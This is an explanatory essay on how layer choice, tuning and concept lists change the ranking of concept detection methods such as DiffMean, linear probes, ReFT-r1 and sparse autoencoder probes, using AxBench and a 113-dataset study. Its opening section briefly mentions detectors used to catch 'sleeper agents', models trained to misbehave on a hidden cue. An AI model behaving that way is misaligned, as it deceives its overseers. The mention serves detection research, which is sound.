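# How Layer Choice, Tuning Effort and Concept Selection Change the Ranking of Concept Detection Methods

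## What is compared, and how a ranking is produced

Concept detection is the task of scoring how strongly a named concept is present in a piece of text, and then checking the scores against labels. The concept can be almost anything a person can name, such as legal language, mathematical notation or the mention of a living room. Most concept detectors work on the numbers that a language model computes while it processes the text, whereas ordinary text classifiers work on the words. Researchers build concept detectors both to learn what a model represents internally and for practical uses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier uses that include detecting safety-relevant quantities and catching synthetic "sleeper agents", which are models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a hidden cue.

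There are about ten concept detection methods, and papers that compare them usually rank them. The ranking depends on the methods and also on choices that the researchers make before they score any texts.

### Activations and layers

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using the tokens before it. A token's list at the output of a layer is called its activation at that layer. Much of the evidence comes from Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2024. It has 42 layers, and each activation contains 3,584 numbers. A 300-token passage therefore yields 300 activations at each layer and 12,600 across all layers.

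A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's activation can carry information about the entire passage. Most detectors use a single layer, so the researcher has to choose which one.

### How each method turns a text into a score

The simplest detector is the difference in means, or DiffMean. Researchers collect texts that contain the concept (positive examples) and texts that don't (negative examples), average the activations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. With $x$ for an activation and $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the sizes of the two groups,

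$$w = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j \in \text{neg}} x_j, \qquad \text{score}(x) = w \cdot x .$$

*MAxBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, defines the direction in the same way. Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the positives are (3, 1) and (5, 1), their average is (4, 1), and if the negatives are (1, 1) and (1, 3), their average is (1, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction $w$ = (3, −1), and a new activation (2, 0) scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 6. Once the examples and the layer are fixed, there is nothing left to adjust. A direction obtained from contrasting examples in this way is called a reading vector.

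A linear probe also ends up with a direction, but gets there by training a classifier, usually logistic regression. The probe's output is a probability,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

and training picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Unlike DiffMean, the probe can discount a component of the activation that varies a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept. The cost is a risk of fitting accidents. In 3,584 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,024 training activations perfectly, however one assigns the labels. The last term in the formula, the regularisation penalty, holds this in check by punishing large weights, and someone has to set its strength $\lambda$.

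Two further directions come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. The PCA detector applies this analysis to the activations of positive examples. Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies it to differences between pairs of activations, after scaling each difference to length one. Neither method optimizes for scoring positives above negatives, so the line may well track topic or style instead of the concept. PCA also leaves the sign of the direction undetermined. Both $w$ and $-w$ describe the same line, but they rank the texts in opposite orders.

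*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) together with its benchmark. The method trains one direction for both detection and steering. Detection uses the dot product as before, with negative values set to zero. Steering adds the direction to the activations while the model generates text, so that the concept appears in the output.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without concept labels, that re-expresses each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Kantamneni and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million entries on Gemma-2-9B. Each entry is called a feature, and nearly all features have the value zero for any given token. After training, a language model writes a short description of each feature based on the texts where that feature's value is highest.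 To detect a concept with a single SAE feature, researchers choose the feature whose description matches the concept and use its value as the score. In a variant called SAE-A, they instead choose the feature that best separates the labelled training texts.

An SAE probe combines several features. Kantamneni and colleagues average each feature over the positive training texts and over the negative ones, then keep the $k$ features whose two averages differ most ($k$ is 16 or 128 in the main experiments). They train a logistic regression on only those features, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to exactly zero. *MAxBench* uses a different selection rule, ranking features by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between a feature's activity and the yes-or-no label.

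The last two methods use no activations. A bag-of-words classifier is trained on how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. It is a useful baseline because, if it scores well on a benchmark, vocabulary gives away much of the answer. In prompting, researchers ask a language model whether the concept is present. A yes-or-no answer gives a crude score, but researchers can also obtain a graded one. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, subtracted the model's internal score for the word "No" from its score for "Yes". They did this with an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation it receives in place of text.

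### Putting the scores on one scale

Concept detection methods score texts on different scales. A dot product might range from −40 to 200, a probability ranges from 0 to 1, and an SAE feature is zero most of the time. Researchers therefore compare methods using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on how each method orders the texts. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

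For example, a method might give two positive texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative texts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positive scores higher in every pair except the one with 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change the AUROC.

The rule for ties matters because many SAE activations are exactly zero. If a feature is active on 40 percent of the positive texts and none of the negative ones, it is always right when active. But the other 60 percent of positives tie with every negative at zero, and each tie counts as half, so the feature's AUROC is a mediocre 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

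Users also can't determine from AUROC what score should trigger an alarm, or how many false alarms to expect when the concept is rare. For that reason, the benchmark's software repository, Stanford NLP's *AxBench*, includes a separate evaluation with a hundred negatives for each positive.

### From choices to a league table

A ranking of detection methods comes out of a chain of eight steps:

1. Pick a list of concepts.
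2. Collect or generate labelled texts for each concept, and split them into training and test sets.
3. Choose the layer.
4. Choose each method's settings, such as the penalty $\lambda$ of a probe, the number $k$ of features in an SAE probe or the wording of a prompt.
5. Choose a pooling rule, which turns many tokens into one score per text.
6. Compute one AUROC per method and concept on the test texts.
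7. Average over the concepts.
8. Sort the methods by their averages.

Of these choices, the concept list, the layer and the settings cause the most trouble. Changing any of them may change the ranking, even if the methods stay the same.

The other steps also affect the results. For example, the negatives among the labelled texts determine how hard the task is. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested detectors on ten AxBench concepts using both random negatives and "hard" ones, which are texts on a related topic that avoid the concept. (For a concept about JSON objects, a hard negative might be code that handles data without any JSON in it.) Against all negatives, a DiffMean direction built by an AI agent reached a mean AUROC of 0.892 and the activation oracle reached 0.877. Against the hard negatives alone, the figures were 0.856 and 0.756, so the order stayed the same but the gap grew from 0.015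 to 0.100. The hard-negative figures are rough because there were only two to eight hard negatives per concept.

Pooling comes in two forms. One can pool the activations first and score the result, or score every token and then pool the scores. For a linear detector and a plain average the two agree, because the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w \cdot x_t = w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\Big).$$

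This isn't true of a maximum. Taking the maximum token score suits a concept that appears in one phrase of a long text, because averaging would dilute it.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the most systematic test of pooling. It compares 19 rules on 17 concepts and three models of seven to nine billion parameters, holding the rest of the procedure fixed. A software fault made one of the rules identical to plain averaging. The best rule, a hierarchical one, had a mean AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.770 for plain averaging, 0.764 for the last token alone and 0.748 for the maximum. The first token scored 0.502, as expected, since no text precedes it. All of these rules pool activations before scoring, so the weak result for the maximum doesn't apply to taking the maximum of token scores.

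Agarwal's data also show that averaging over concepts in step 7 can hide how much the choice of rule matters for some of them. The best rule leads the last token by only 0.016 on average, but by between 0.042 and 0.113 on concepts of middling difficulty. The average is smaller because it includes concepts that were easy for nearly every sensible rule and others that stayed near chance under all of them, where the choice can't matter much.

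The ranking can also depend on how the average weights each concept. Most comparisons take the mean over tasks, so if a third of the concepts are near-copies of one another, a method that happens to suit them gets credit many times for nearly the same result. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead groups the 113 labelled tasks in its benchmark into 60 concept families and averages by family, so that a large family counts no more than a small one.

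### AxBench

Most of the numbers in this debate come from two comparisons. The first is the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, which appeared in January 2025 and covers both detection and steering. It tests detection at four sites, each a single layer of one model: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each site has 500 concepts, which the researchers took from descriptions of SAE features. A language model generated the texts, which Stanford NLP says cost under a cent per concept.

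Each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. In the ten-concept subset that Balasubramanian and Feizi describe, each concept's test set has 36 positives and 36 random negatives, plus the few hard negatives. Without the hard negatives, there are 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of a positive and a negative. If a single positive text falls from the top of the ordering to the bottom, it is then ranked wrongly in 36 pairs, which lowers that concept's AUROC by about 0.028. Smaller differences are worth looking at only when averaged over hundreds of concepts.

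The averages below come from the leaderboard kept by Stanford's natural language processing group. The supervised steering vector is a direction that the researchers trained only for steering and then reused for detection.

| Method | Mean AUROC over the four sites |
|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 |
| Prompting | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with training labels (SAE-A) | 0.917 |
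| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 |
| LAT | 0.712 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| PCA | 0.652 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that representation-based methods such as DiffMean detect concepts best and that SAEs are not competitive. By subtraction, the first three methods lie within 0.004 of each other and the first seven within 0.030, after which there is a drop of 0.200 to LAT. So the table really contains two groups, and the claim that SAE features do badly rests on the wide gap between them, while the claim that DiffMean comes first rests on a gap of two thousandths. The bag-of-words result is a warning about the material: counting words gets within 0.028 of the winner. (Two methods based on gradients, which the table leaves out, averaged 0.426 and 0.246. Below 0.5, a method puts negatives above positives more often than not.)

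### The 113-dataset study

Kantamneni and colleagues published their paper a month later, in February 2025. They asked a narrower question: whether adding SAE probes improves results for someone who can already use the standard probing methods. They gathered 113 existing datasets with yes-or-no labels, covering a wide range of tasks, such as telling whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", whether a headline made the front page, or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The test sets average 1,945 examples and none has fewer than 100, so each score is much less noisy than a single AxBench score.

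All the detectors use the activation of the last token, taken from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B for the main results. The researchers repeated the core experiments at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the SAE probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Under standard conditions, each had up to 1,024 training examples. Further experiments made detection harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, skewing the balance of positives and negatives, flipping up to half of the labels, or testing on texts that differed systematically from the training texts, such as translations into another language.

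The researchers used a test they call the "quiver of arrows" rather than simply ranking the methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data (labelled data kept separate from the training and test sets) and recorded its AUROC on the test set. They did this once with only ordinary classifiers in the quiver and once with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures how much SAE probes help a practitioner who can't see the test data in advance. It can be negative, because an SAE probe may score best on the validation data but do worse on the test set than the classifier it replaced.

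Under standard conditions, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of datasets and did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the harder conditions. The replication on Llama-3.1-8B produced similar results overall, though SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on a few more datasets.

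The two studies test different SAE methods, so their results are not a single finding that SAEs lose. The SAE method in the bottom group of the AxBench table uses a single feature chosen by its description, and it trails the leaders by about 0.25 AUROC. The one in the 113-dataset study is a classifier trained on up to 128 features, and it falls only slightly short of a strong baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues tested neither DiffMean nor prompting, and Wu and colleagues did not test SAE probes, so no table compares all of these methods under the same conditions. The studies share only one detector, the logistic probe on raw activations, and one site, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

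## How the layer changes the order of methods

DiffMean has the best average in the AxBench table, but it doesn't come first at any of the four sites included in that average. The table below shows the mean AUROC that Wu and colleagues report for each method at each site, with the method's rank among the ten in brackets.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
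| DiffMean | 0.948 (2) | 0.946 (3=) | 0.955 (2) | 0.921 (3) |
| Linear probe | 0.940 (3) | 0.946 (3=) | 0.933 (4) | 0.942 (2) |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.952 (1) | 0.965 (1) | 0.966 (1) | 0.869 (6) |
| Prompting | 0.910 (6) | 0.921 (6) | 0.940 (3) | 0.943 (1) |
| SAE feature chosen with training labels (SAE-A) | 0.924 (5) | 0.911 (7) | 0.924 (5) | 0.907 (5) |
| Bag of words | 0.909 (7) | 0.931 (5) | 0.904 (7) | 0.912 (4) |
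| Supervised steering vector | 0.934 (4) | 0.950 (2) | 0.910 (6) | 0.854 (7) |
| LAT | 0.742 (8) | 0.809 (8) | 0.572 (9) | 0.725 (8) |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.735 (9) | 0.755 (9) | 0.631 (8) | 0.659 (9) |
| PCA | 0.714 (10) | 0.712 (10) | 0.559 (10) | 0.622 (10) |

ReFT-r1 ranks first at both 2B sites and at layer 20 of the 9B model, where it scores 0.966. At layer 31 of the 9B model it scores 0.869 and ranks sixth. Prompting ranks sixth at both 2B sites, third at layer 20 of the 9B model and first at layer 31. LAT, PCA and the SAE feature chosen by its description are the bottom three at all four sites.

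The overall winner therefore depends on which sites go into the average. Without layer 31 of the 9B model, ReFT-r1 would lead with 0.961, ahead of DiffMean's 0.950. Without layer 20 of the same model, the linear probe would lead with 0.943 and DiffMean would have 0.938. DiffMean keeps first place only if the missing site is one of the two in the 2B model. (Wu and colleagues don't give these averages, or the correlations and differences below. They follow from the table by arithmetic.)

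DiffMean leads the linear probe by 0.002 overall, a small margin because larger gaps at individual layers nearly cancel. At layer 20 of the 9B model, DiffMean is ahead by 0.022, and at layer 31 it is behind by 0.021.

### Two stable groups, with an unstable order at the top

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, one takes the difference $d$ between each method's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For $n$ methods without ties,

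$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Between the two 9B columns, ReFT-r1 moves five places and contributes 25 to the sum. Bag of words moves three places and contributes 9. Prompting and the linear probe each move two and contribute 4 apiece, and four other methods move one place each. The sum is 46, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 46}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.72 .$$

That looks like fairly good agreement. But most of it comes from the three weakest methods staying at the bottom. For the top seven alone, the sum is 44 and

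$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 44}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.21 .$$

With seven methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so 0.21 is compatible with no relationship. Someone who knew the order at layer 20 could safely predict which methods would do badly at layer 31, but could say little about which of the others would do best.

ReFT-r1 accounts for more than half of the disagreement among the top seven methods. Without it, the correlation for the other six is about 0.66. The two layers of the 2B model also agree more closely, with correlations of about 0.91 for all ten methods and 0.74 for the top seven. Much of the instability therefore comes from ReFT-r1 at one site.

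A change in rank can also misrepresent how much a score changed. LAT gains 0.153 between the two 9B layers, the largest change in the table, but moves up only one place because the next method is still 0.129 above it. Bag of words gains 0.008 and moves up three places because the methods around it have similar scores.

### Separating the layer from the texts

Each site has its own list of concepts, and therefore its own texts, so moving from layer 20 to layer 31 changes both the activations and the test. The differences between the columns are therefore not enough to conclude that ReFT-r1 works badly at layer 31.

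Testing both concept lists at both layers would resolve this cleanly. Wu and colleagues did something similar across models. They trained ReFT-r1 on each model with the other model's concepts, then learned a linear map to convert directions from one model to the other. The converted directions scored 0.954 on the 2B model and 0.974 on the 9B model, compared with 0.965 and 0.966 for directions trained in the usual way. Concept lists can therefore be swapped between sites. However, this experiment used layer 20 in both models, so it does not explain the fall at layer 31.

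Two methods in the table, prompting and bag of words, serve as a partial control because neither uses Gemma's activations, so the choice of layer can't affect them directly. In the prompting baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rates the presence of the concept as 0, 1 or 2. If the scores of these two methods change from one site to the next, the cause is the texts or chance.

| Method | Change in the 2B model, layer 10 to 20 | Change in the 9B model, layer 20 to 31 |
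|---|---|---|
| Prompting (uses no layer) | +0.011 | +0.003 |
| Bag of words (uses no layer) | +0.022 | +0.008 |
| Linear probe | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| SAE-A | −0.013 | −0.017 |
| DiffMean | −0.002 | −0.034 |
| Supervised steering vector | +0.016 | −0.056 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.013 | −0.097 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | +0.020 | +0.028 |
| PCA | −0.002 | +0.063 |
| LAT | +0.067 | +0.153 |

In the 9B model, the two layer-free methods improve by less than 0.01, while ReFT-r1 drops by 0.097. This suggests that the layer 31 texts are about as easy as the layer 20 texts, and that most of the drop comes from the activations. In the 2B model, by contrast, the activation-based methods in the top seven change by at most 0.016, which is less than the change for bag of words, so the new texts alone could explain the changes in ranking.

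This is only a rough control. Two concept lists can be equally easy to recognise from the words and still differ in how well a single direction captures them. Bag of words may also be detecting differences between writers rather than the concepts, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and the Gemma model wrote the ordinary negatives. Both 9B sites have the same pair of writers, so the bag-of-words score could hold steady even if the concepts became harder. Prompting gives only three possible ratings, so it produces many ties, which could hide a moderate change in difficulty. Poor tuning at layer 31 is another possible cause, since the paper lists one group of settings per model rather than per layer.

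The slightly different mix of concepts at each layer cannot by itself explain why ReFT-r1's average AUROC drops between layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Wu and colleagues assign each concept to text, code or mathematics, and text concepts make up 66.8 percent of the list at layer 20 and 63.4 percent at layer 31. Even if ReFT-r1 had an AUROC of 1 on every text concept and 0 on all the others, this shift would lower its average by only 0.034, about a third of the actual drop.

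The linear probe, which uses a single direction like ReFT-r1, reaches 0.942 at layer 31 on the same texts. Good directions for these concepts therefore still exist at layer 31, but ReFT-r1's training does not find them.

The supervised steering vector has the second-largest drop, and it shares two features with ReFT-r1 that might explain both methods' drops. Both learn a direction partly or wholly by adding it to the activations and rewarding the model for producing the positive texts. Both also set negative detection scores to zero, which creates ties if many texts score zero. We can't separate these two explanations using the published scores.

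Training through the model's output may cause trouble at layer 31 because few later layers remain for an added direction to influence. Training may therefore favour a direction that promotes particular words over one that marks the concept. ReFT-r1's steering score also falls, from 0.630 to 0.401 on a scale from 0 to 2.

The 2B results count against this explanation, at least in its simple form. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so its layer 20 is about 77 percent of the way through the model, compared with 74 percent for layer 31 of the 9B model, and even fewer layers remain after it. Yet ReFT-r1 scores 0.965 for detection there, almost its best result, and the supervised steering vector gets its highest score. Steering did get worse in the 2B model, from 0.633 at layer 10 to 0.509 at layer 20, but detection improved.

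A shortage of training data doesn't seem to explain the drop either. Wu and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 on between 6 and 144 examples for ten concepts and found that performance levelled off beyond a certain point. The cause is still unknown, so the drop doesn't support a general rule about late layers.

### Why some methods depend more on depth

There are good reasons to expect the choice of layer to affect methods differently, though AxBench can't isolate these reasons. The simplest is that methods differ in how many features they can use. A model might represent a concept with one clear feature at one layer and many weak features at another. A detector that uses a single feature will do well at the layer with the clear feature and badly at the other, while a dense probe, which can put weight on every component of the activation, may do well at both.

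A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. If a detector's scores for positives and negatives follow two bell curves of the same width, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{2}\times\text{spread}}\right),$$

where the gap is the distance between the two averages, the spread is the standard deviation within each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one layer has a feature with a gap of three spreads. That feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.98.

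Suppose another layer has no such feature but has 128 independent ones, each with a gap of half a spread. Any one of them gives an AUROC of only 0.64. If a probe adds up 16 of them, the gap grows 16-fold but the spread only fourfold, because independent noise partly cancels. The combined gap is then two spreads, and the AUROC is 0.92. A dense probe that adds up all 128 exceeds 0.999. Changing layers would lower the AUROC by 0.34 for the one-feature detector and by 0.06 for the 16-feature probe, but would not lower it for the dense probe.

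Real features overlap, and a probe has to learn its weights from limited data, so combining features will help less in practice. But the direction of the effect should be the same.

AxBench is a poor test of this effect because its concepts come from descriptions of SAE features at the layers it tests. If the description is accurate, the dictionary at that layer must contain a suitable feature, which is not guaranteed for a concept that comes from elsewhere. SAE-A, which uses the training labels to find a suitable feature, scores between 0.907 and 0.924 at all four sites, and among the activation-based methods only the linear probe varies less. Choosing the feature by its description gives much worse results with the same dictionaries, so the main problem with that method in AxBench is that the description leads to the wrong feature.

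The order of DiffMean and the linear probe reverses between the two 9B layers, probably because the probe, unlike DiffMean, can discount noisy components. Both methods are dense, so the difference between sparse and dense methods can't explain the reversal.

Suppose an activation has two components and the concept raises both by 1. At one layer, each component has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. DiffMean weights them equally and gets an AUROC of 0.84, and no other weighting does better. At a second layer, the noise in the second component has a standard deviation of 3. The concept still raises both components by 1, so DiffMean still weights them equally, and its AUROC falls to 0.67. The best possible weighting gives the second component one ninth of the weight of the first and reaches 0.77.

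A linear probe tries to learn that better weighting, but in AxBench it has to estimate thousands of weights from 144 examples, which introduces error at every layer. DiffMean should therefore score higher where the noise is fairly even, and the probe where the noise is uneven enough for better weighting to outweigh the estimation error. If the noise becomes more uneven with depth, this would produce the reversal in the 9B model. It would also fit the 2B model, where DiffMean leads by 0.008 at layer 10 and the two tie at layer 20, though a gap that small could easily come from the texts. The AUROC scores can't show whether the noise does become more uneven with depth in these models. Two layers per model are also too few to show where the curves cross, or whether they cross more than once.

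PCA and LAT should be the most sensitive to layer choice, since they follow whatever varies most, which may be the concept at some layers and something unrelated at others. LAT's scores range from 0.572 to 0.809 over the four sites, a wider range than any other method's in the table. It stays near the bottom of the ranking because even its best score is well below those of the top seven.

### The dispute over layer 20

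A disagreement about the 113-dataset study centres on few features versus many. Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B because their ordinary classifiers did best there, then used that layer for every dataset and for the SAE probes too.

In the discussion of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by lead authors Subhash and Josh summarising the study, Demian Till objected that using the same layer for all tasks is unfair. He argued that the model may well represent a concept with a few features at some layer other than 20. An SAE probe restricted to a small number of features would then do badly at layer 20, whereas the ordinary classifiers could still combine many weakly related features, or build a better one with a nonlinear method. Using the wrong layer would hurt both kinds of classifier, but it would hurt the SAE probes more.

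Till gave two other reasons why even a perfect SAE could lose this comparison, and a better choice of layer wouldn't fix either. The model might not have a linear feature for the concept at any layer. Till's tentative example was whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. Or the concept might combine many basic features, more than the probe is allowed to use. For the layer problem, Till proposed including every method in the quiver at each of a range of layers, so that validation performance would determine both the layer and the method.

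Another participant in the thread called the objection a "fair point", agreeing that the choice could matter in principle and that it somewhat favours ordinary probes over SAEs. But they said a big difference would be surprising.

Some of the study's results support the mechanism Till describes. SAE probes improved on average when Kantamneni and colleagues let them use more features. If one or two features at layer 20 captured most of the concepts, extra features would have added little.

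Individual tasks differ, though. For three of them, the researchers took the eight features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples. They had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, rank these features by how relevant their descriptions were, then built probes from the top one, the top two and so on up to all eight. They tested the probes on texts that differed systematically from the training texts.

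On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the most relevant feature was described as "mentions of living rooms". Used alone, it beat the eight-feature probe by 0.024 AUROC. For deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers concluded that all eight features were needed. Layer 20 thus seems to have a single feature for living rooms, but only features that each capture part of the politician concept. Another layer may have a single feature for politicians, a possibility Till raised, but these probes all used layer 20.

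On a task about logical entailment, the single most relevant feature also did better than all eight together, by 0.052. This doesn't refute Till's guess about entailment, because one feature can do better than eight without detecting entailment well. The other seven may have picked up chance patterns in the training texts.

The replication on Llama-3.1-8B gives similar results, but it is limited evidence that they hold at other layers, because it also uses one layer for all tasks, at almost the same relative depth. Llama's layer 16 is 50 percent of the way through its 32 layers, and Gemma's layer 20 is 48 percent of the way through.

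The best reason to expect only a modest effect is an experiment that widened the search over tokens instead of layers. When Subhash and Josh let the SAE probes take each feature's maximum over all tokens, the probes won on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent. But the ordinary methods were still using only the last token. Against a baseline that could also use all tokens, the SAE probes won on 8.7 percent.

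Layers could behave in the same way. If every method could use its best layer for each task, the SAE probes would probably gain, but so would their competitors, and only the difference between their gains would affect the ranking. The comparison with tokens is loose, however, because Till argues that ordinary classifiers already do reasonably well at an unsuitable layer, which would leave them less to gain from a better one. Only a search over layers for both the SAE probes and their competitors can settle this, and it must choose the layer without using the test data.

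### Concepts that form over a range of layers

Till's objection depends on different concepts being easiest to detect at different depths. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) provides evidence on how concepts develop through a model and argues against treating the best layer as the place where a concept is located. Each layer adds to what earlier layers have written, so a concept that is clearest at layer 15 was formed over the layers leading up to it.

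Henry followed seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, through 35 models from eight families. The method measures how far apart the activations of two contrasting sets of texts are at each layer, which gives a separation curve over the depth of the model. It also measures how quickly the separation changes from layer to layer and how coherent the separating direction is. A "concept allocation zone" is the stretch of layers around a peak in the separation curve, between the low points on either side.

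The curves often had more than one peak, so a concept can have several good layers, possibly far apart, and the layers between them could be worse. Two test layers might then fall on the peaks for one concept and in a dip for another. Averaging over many concepts would smooth out these differences, which is one reason the best layer on average can be a poor choice for a particular task.

Henry also reports that the direction separating a concept keeps rotating within a zone and settles only after the zone ends. A detector trained at one layer will therefore gradually become misaligned with the concept when used at later layers in the zone. Training a new probe at each layer can avoid this problem.

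The choice of layer may matter less in some models than in others. In models that Henry describes as encoding concepts redundantly, removing the concept's direction had much the same effect whichever layer Henry chose. In models with sparser encoding, the measurable signal was concentrated at the peak. Henry's results concern removing a concept rather than detecting it, so they are at most a hint that rankings would be more stable across the layers of a redundant model.

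There are reasons for some caution about the framework. Henry's detector has no significance threshold, so it counts every small bump in a curve as a zone, though with a low score. The results didn't support one of the predictions fixed before the analysis, that the middle of a zone would be the best place to intervene. The August 2026 version of the paper also corrects and retracts some claims from the original May version.

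Henry's directions come from differences in means, so the curves show how well only one kind of reading vector works at each layer. A linear probe or a single SAE feature could work best at a different layer. If the noise explanation above is right, DiffMean and logistic regression should differ most at layers where the averages of the two groups are far apart but the noise is very uneven. Running both methods on the same texts at every layer and measuring the noise along each direction would test this.

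## Choosing a layer without using the test data

If the best layer differs between methods and concepts, researchers have to search for it. The simplest search, training a detector at every layer and reporting the highest AUROC on the test texts, overstates how well the detector works, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. To avoid this, researchers have to choose the layer using other labelled data. They can do so in several ways, which favour different methods.

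### How much the best of many layers overstates

Suppose a detector has a true AUROC of 0.90 at every layer, meaning that it would score 0.90 on an unlimited supply of test texts. On a real test set its score will be somewhat higher or lower, depending on which texts happen to be in it. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of this deviation. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for it in 1982. With $A$ for the true AUROC and $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the numbers of positive and negative test texts,

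$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+ n_-}}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random positives both score above the same random negative, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. For an AxBench concept with 36 positives and 36 random negatives, $Q_1$ is 0.818 and $Q_2$ is 0.853, which gives

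$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 35 \times 0.0082 + 35 \times 0.0426}{1296}} \approx 0.038 .$$

With 32 layers, the detector gets 32 such scores. If their errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest score would on average be 2.07 standard errors, or about 0.08, above the truth. The researcher would report 0.98 for a detector that scores 0.90 on new texts. Even with independent errors, the overstatement would be somewhat smaller, because AUROC can't exceed 1 and this limits the upward errors.

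In practice, errors at different layers are far from independent, because every layer processes the same test texts and builds on the layers before it. A text that misleads the detector at layer 15 will probably mislead it at layer 16 too. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to detect whether an answer is correct and compared the probes' weights across layers. Within the same phase of the model (early, middle or late), the similarity averaged 0.81.

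To see what correlation does, split each layer's error into a part that all layers share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every score together, so it can't help one layer beat another, and on average it is zero. Only the separate parts inflate the winner. If the errors of any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the expected overstatement is

$$c_m \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}\,,$$

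where $c_m$ is the average highest value among $m$ independent draws from a standard bell curve (1.63 for 12 layers, 2.07 for 32). With a correlation of 0.9, the overstatement in the example falls from 0.08 to 0.025.

Averaging over concepts reduces this overestimate much further if the researcher picks one layer for all of them. Over 500 concepts, the standard error of the average is 0.038/√500, or 0.0017, so even if the layers' errors were independent, the best of 32 averages would be only 0.0035 too high. Far fewer tasks can be enough to distinguish layers of nearly equal quality. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares probes for 25 tasks at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Layer 31 scores 0.838 and layer 29 scores 0.836, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024).

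Picking a separate layer for each concept brings the problem back. Each concept's best score is then about 0.025 too high, and so is the average over all 500 concepts. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors because most of them go in the same direction.

This can change a ranking because methods don't benefit equally. Prompting and bag of words, for example, gain nothing from a search over layers. In the AxBench averages, DiffMean leads prompting by 0.013. If Wu and colleagues had picked the best layer for each concept on the test texts, a bonus of 0.025 could have produced the whole lead. Among the methods that do use activations, those whose errors vary more from layer to layer gain more. (A search over penalties or prompts inflates scores in the same way.)

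Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured the overstatement directly in *Character Information in Language Models*. They trained probes on 12 layers in each of 16 models to recover properties such as a word's last letter. Depending on the task, the peak accuracy across layers was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy at a layer chosen without the test examples.

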